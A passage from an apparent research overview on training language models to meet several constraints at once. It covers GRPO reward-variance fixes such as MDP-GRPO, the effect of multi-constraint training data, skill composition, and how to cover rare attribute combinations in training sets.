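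GRPO learns from differences in reward between drafts in the same group. If all 16 drafts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that request. This is likely for rare combinations, since the model may write 16 notices that are all formal and humourless.

Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *MDP-GRPO*, tackled this problem with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Their method also compares each reward with a fixed standard, which is to meet half of the constraints. For a request with $C$ constraints, where $r$ is the share that the answer meets, the extra term is

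$$\delta = 2\sqrt{C}\,(r - 0.5).$$

A group of equally bad answers now produces a negative signal where plain GRPO would produce none. The method also varies the randomness of the drafts to make them differ more, limits the size of each update, and weights failures more heavily than successes.

The models trained on 3,000 requests with one to six checkable constraints. On 500 similar test requests, Gemma met 54.8% of individual constraints before training, 68.4% after plain GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and 70.3% after the full method. The share of requests where it met every constraint rose from 18.8% to 29.0% with plain GRPO and 32.8% with the full method. Llama gained much less, going from 20.8% to 24.8% and 25.2% on the same measure. On requests with five constraints, a version of the method without the varied randomness met all five about 20% of the time, compared with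 12% for plain GRPO. Plain GRPO produced most of the overall improvement, and the new method mattered more on longer lists of constraints.

The extra term makes 16 humourless notices less likely, but it can't show the model what a formal, funny one looks like. Partial credit has a similar weakness, because a formal, serious notice and an informal, funny one each meet half of the request and earn the same reward. Training doesn't reward combining the two qualities unless the model happens to produce a draft with both. Peng and colleagues found that the chance of at least one correct answer on IFEval was more than 20 points higher with 64 attempts than with one, so their models had successes to learn from. A company would probably need some examples first if its model never produces the combination it wants.

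### What the training data has to contain

The available evidence suggests that training on single attributes is not enough for controlling combinations. In *From Complex to Simple*, He, Zeng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 13B on requests with either mostly one constraint or mostly more than three, then tested them on requests with one to five. On requests with two or more constraints, the models trained on single-constraint data did worse than the original models in seven of eight comparisons. Training on the multi-constraint data raised Vicuna's joint success from 44.7% to 55.9% with two constraints, but lowered it from 30.9% to 22.3% with four. Both models are old and the training answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the size of these effects may not carry over to other models. Chang and colleagues' reinforcement learning on one quality at a time also gave only weak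 evidence of better control over two.

Models don't seem to need training on every combination. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) trained Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B on short texts that showed one, two or three language skills, such as metaphor. It then tested them on up to five skills at once, including some that had appeared in training only on their own. The paper concludes that models can learn to combine skills from examples.

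Recent work on image models supports the same conclusion, although the results may not apply to text. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found that the number of distinct combinations in training mattered more than the number of images. When the training data covered 75% of the colour and shape pairings, the model got both colour and shape right for every missing pairing.

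A spread of combinations can be small. The earlier example of six attributes with five levels each has 375 pairs of levels. Each text covers 15 pairs, so covering them all takes at least 25 combinations, and a standard statistical design called an orthogonal array does it with exactly 25. Five combinations would be enough to include every level once, but the methods in CompMCTG did worst on that kind of data. Zhong and colleagues found that losses grow when the pairs differ, so covering every pair is a sensible minimum, though no study has tested whether 25 combinations would be enough for style.

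The training requests should also be about as long as the real ones. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) trained one image model on simple scenes and another on scenes as complex as those in the test. Training on simple scenes helped more with individual constraints than with meeting all of them together. On scenes more complex than any it had trained on, the first model closed 79% of the gap to the second in its partial score for counting objects, but only 55% in how often it got every count right.

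Common methods of creating training data produce few examples of rare combinations. Both *RECAST* and *VERIF* derive constraints from existing answers, which avoids impossible requests but mostly reproduces combinations that writers and models already favour. A company that wants formal, funny notices would have to choose such unusual pairs deliberately and then find a way to write the examples. A method from He and colleagues could help with constraints that a program can check. GPT-3.5 Turbo met every constraint in 21.5% of its answers when it responded directly to requests with three to five constraints, and in 35.0% when it instead corrected a weaker model's drafts one failed constraint at a time. For tone, a person would still have to decide which corrected notices were good enough to train on.
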